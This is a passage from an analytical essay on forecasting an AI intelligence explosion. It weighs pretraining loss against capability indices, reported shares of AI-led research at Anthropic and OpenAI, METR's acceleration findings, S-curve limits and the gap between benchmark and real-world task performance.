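| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and they gained 15 to 22 points on the index with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 scored clearly lower on the index than o3, even though it was clearly better at predicting text. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with nearly identical losses, scored 130, 133 and 140.

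Companies can also change a model's loss without changing its abilities much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

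Kaplan's figures weaken the loss curve as evidence of acceleration, but they also weaken the argument from diminishing returns. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously by other means. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open models' ability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the best models' overall ability. If the same is true of other models, a scaling law for pretraining describes only about half of the improvement in ability.

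### Proofs and AI-led research

The mathematical results are harder to dismiss as measurement artefacts. In November 2026 mathematicians at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. This result is hard to reconcile with any theory that extra training brings only trivial gains in ability.

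Mathematics is still only one field, and it suits training well because a proof is either valid or not. A model can practise on millions of problems and get a reliable verdict on each. Superintelligence would also have to cover domains where nobody can mark the answers. Chalmers himself allowed that abilities that feed their own growth might not improve all the others.

An intelligence explosion depends on AI research, and AI is doing more of that research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

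AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up progress much, if it took over the tasks that mattered least. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study the effect on progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its main conclusions. Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

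Taken at face value, the finding bears directly on Thorstad's bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour adds to the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing for experiments holds it back.
3. More effort produces better AI.

He thinks the 2026 evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger, but his view of the second has changed only slightly. If AI labour alone has doubled the pace of research, then at least half of the research process must be open to acceleration, by the same arithmetic that limits the overall speed-up to a factor of ten when nine-tenths of the process can be accelerated. That rules out the most pessimistic views of bottlenecks but leaves open whether the limit is a factor of three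 or of a hundred. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

### Extending the newer curves

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of progress in AI research could come around 2027. Moravec and Kurzweil made forecasts of the same form by extending a curve to a threshold and reading off a date.

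The newer inference has an important advantage over the older one because it relies on task lengths, index scores and the pace of research, which are much closer to what is being forecast. Moravec's curve measured an input, the price of computing, so he needed a figure for the brain to turn it into a forecast about minds. The newer measures don't require that figure, so objections about proteins and dendrites do not apply to them. The newer forecasts also look ahead one or two years instead of thirty.

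But nobody knows what loss, index score or length of task corresponds to superintelligence, just as Kurzweil didn't know how much machine computation would bring about his Singularity. The records are also very short. The steep part of OpenAI's loss curve, for example, covers about nine months. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that errors grow quickly once a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it.

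Some of these curves cannot continue. Falling by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in about five years. The model would then have to predict every token of unseen code with certainty, including the names programmers happened to choose. The share of research that AI leads rose more than 26-fold in six months, but another fourfold rise would take it past 100%.

Thorstad expects AI's abilities to follow an S-shaped curve too. He cites a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it later slowed, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

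He is almost certainly right about the shape, just as Moore was right that no exponential lasts forever. But the early part of an S-curve gives very little information about its height. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the bend by only a little over three doublings, which is less than two years if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months. So anyone who says that progress must flatten also needs a reason to think it will flatten below superintelligence. Human ability is not an obvious ceiling, since chess programs kept improving after they surpassed human players.

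Recent history also looks a little like Kurzweil's series of S-curves. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning models instead, and pretraining later recovered. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. But one such shift between methods is weak evidence that another will come when it is needed.

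A more immediate problem is that the curves may reflect performance on tests better than performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, benchmark scores implied that AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google did. One estimate of this task length for the best models of September 2026 was almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes and had grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks tend to use well-defined tasks that a program can mark, while real research often involves unclear goals and awkward tools.

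AI research includes both checkable and open-ended work, so this gap also matters for an intelligence explosion. A program can check whether a new training method lowers the loss for a fixed amount of computing, and AI can try thousands of variations. Deciding which questions justify using a company's chips for a month is closer to Naam's messy work. If checkable work drives most progress, an explosion could begin while AI remains mediocre at open-ended tasks. If not, researchers with good judgement become the bottleneck, and AI's progress will depend on how quickly it acquires that judgement.
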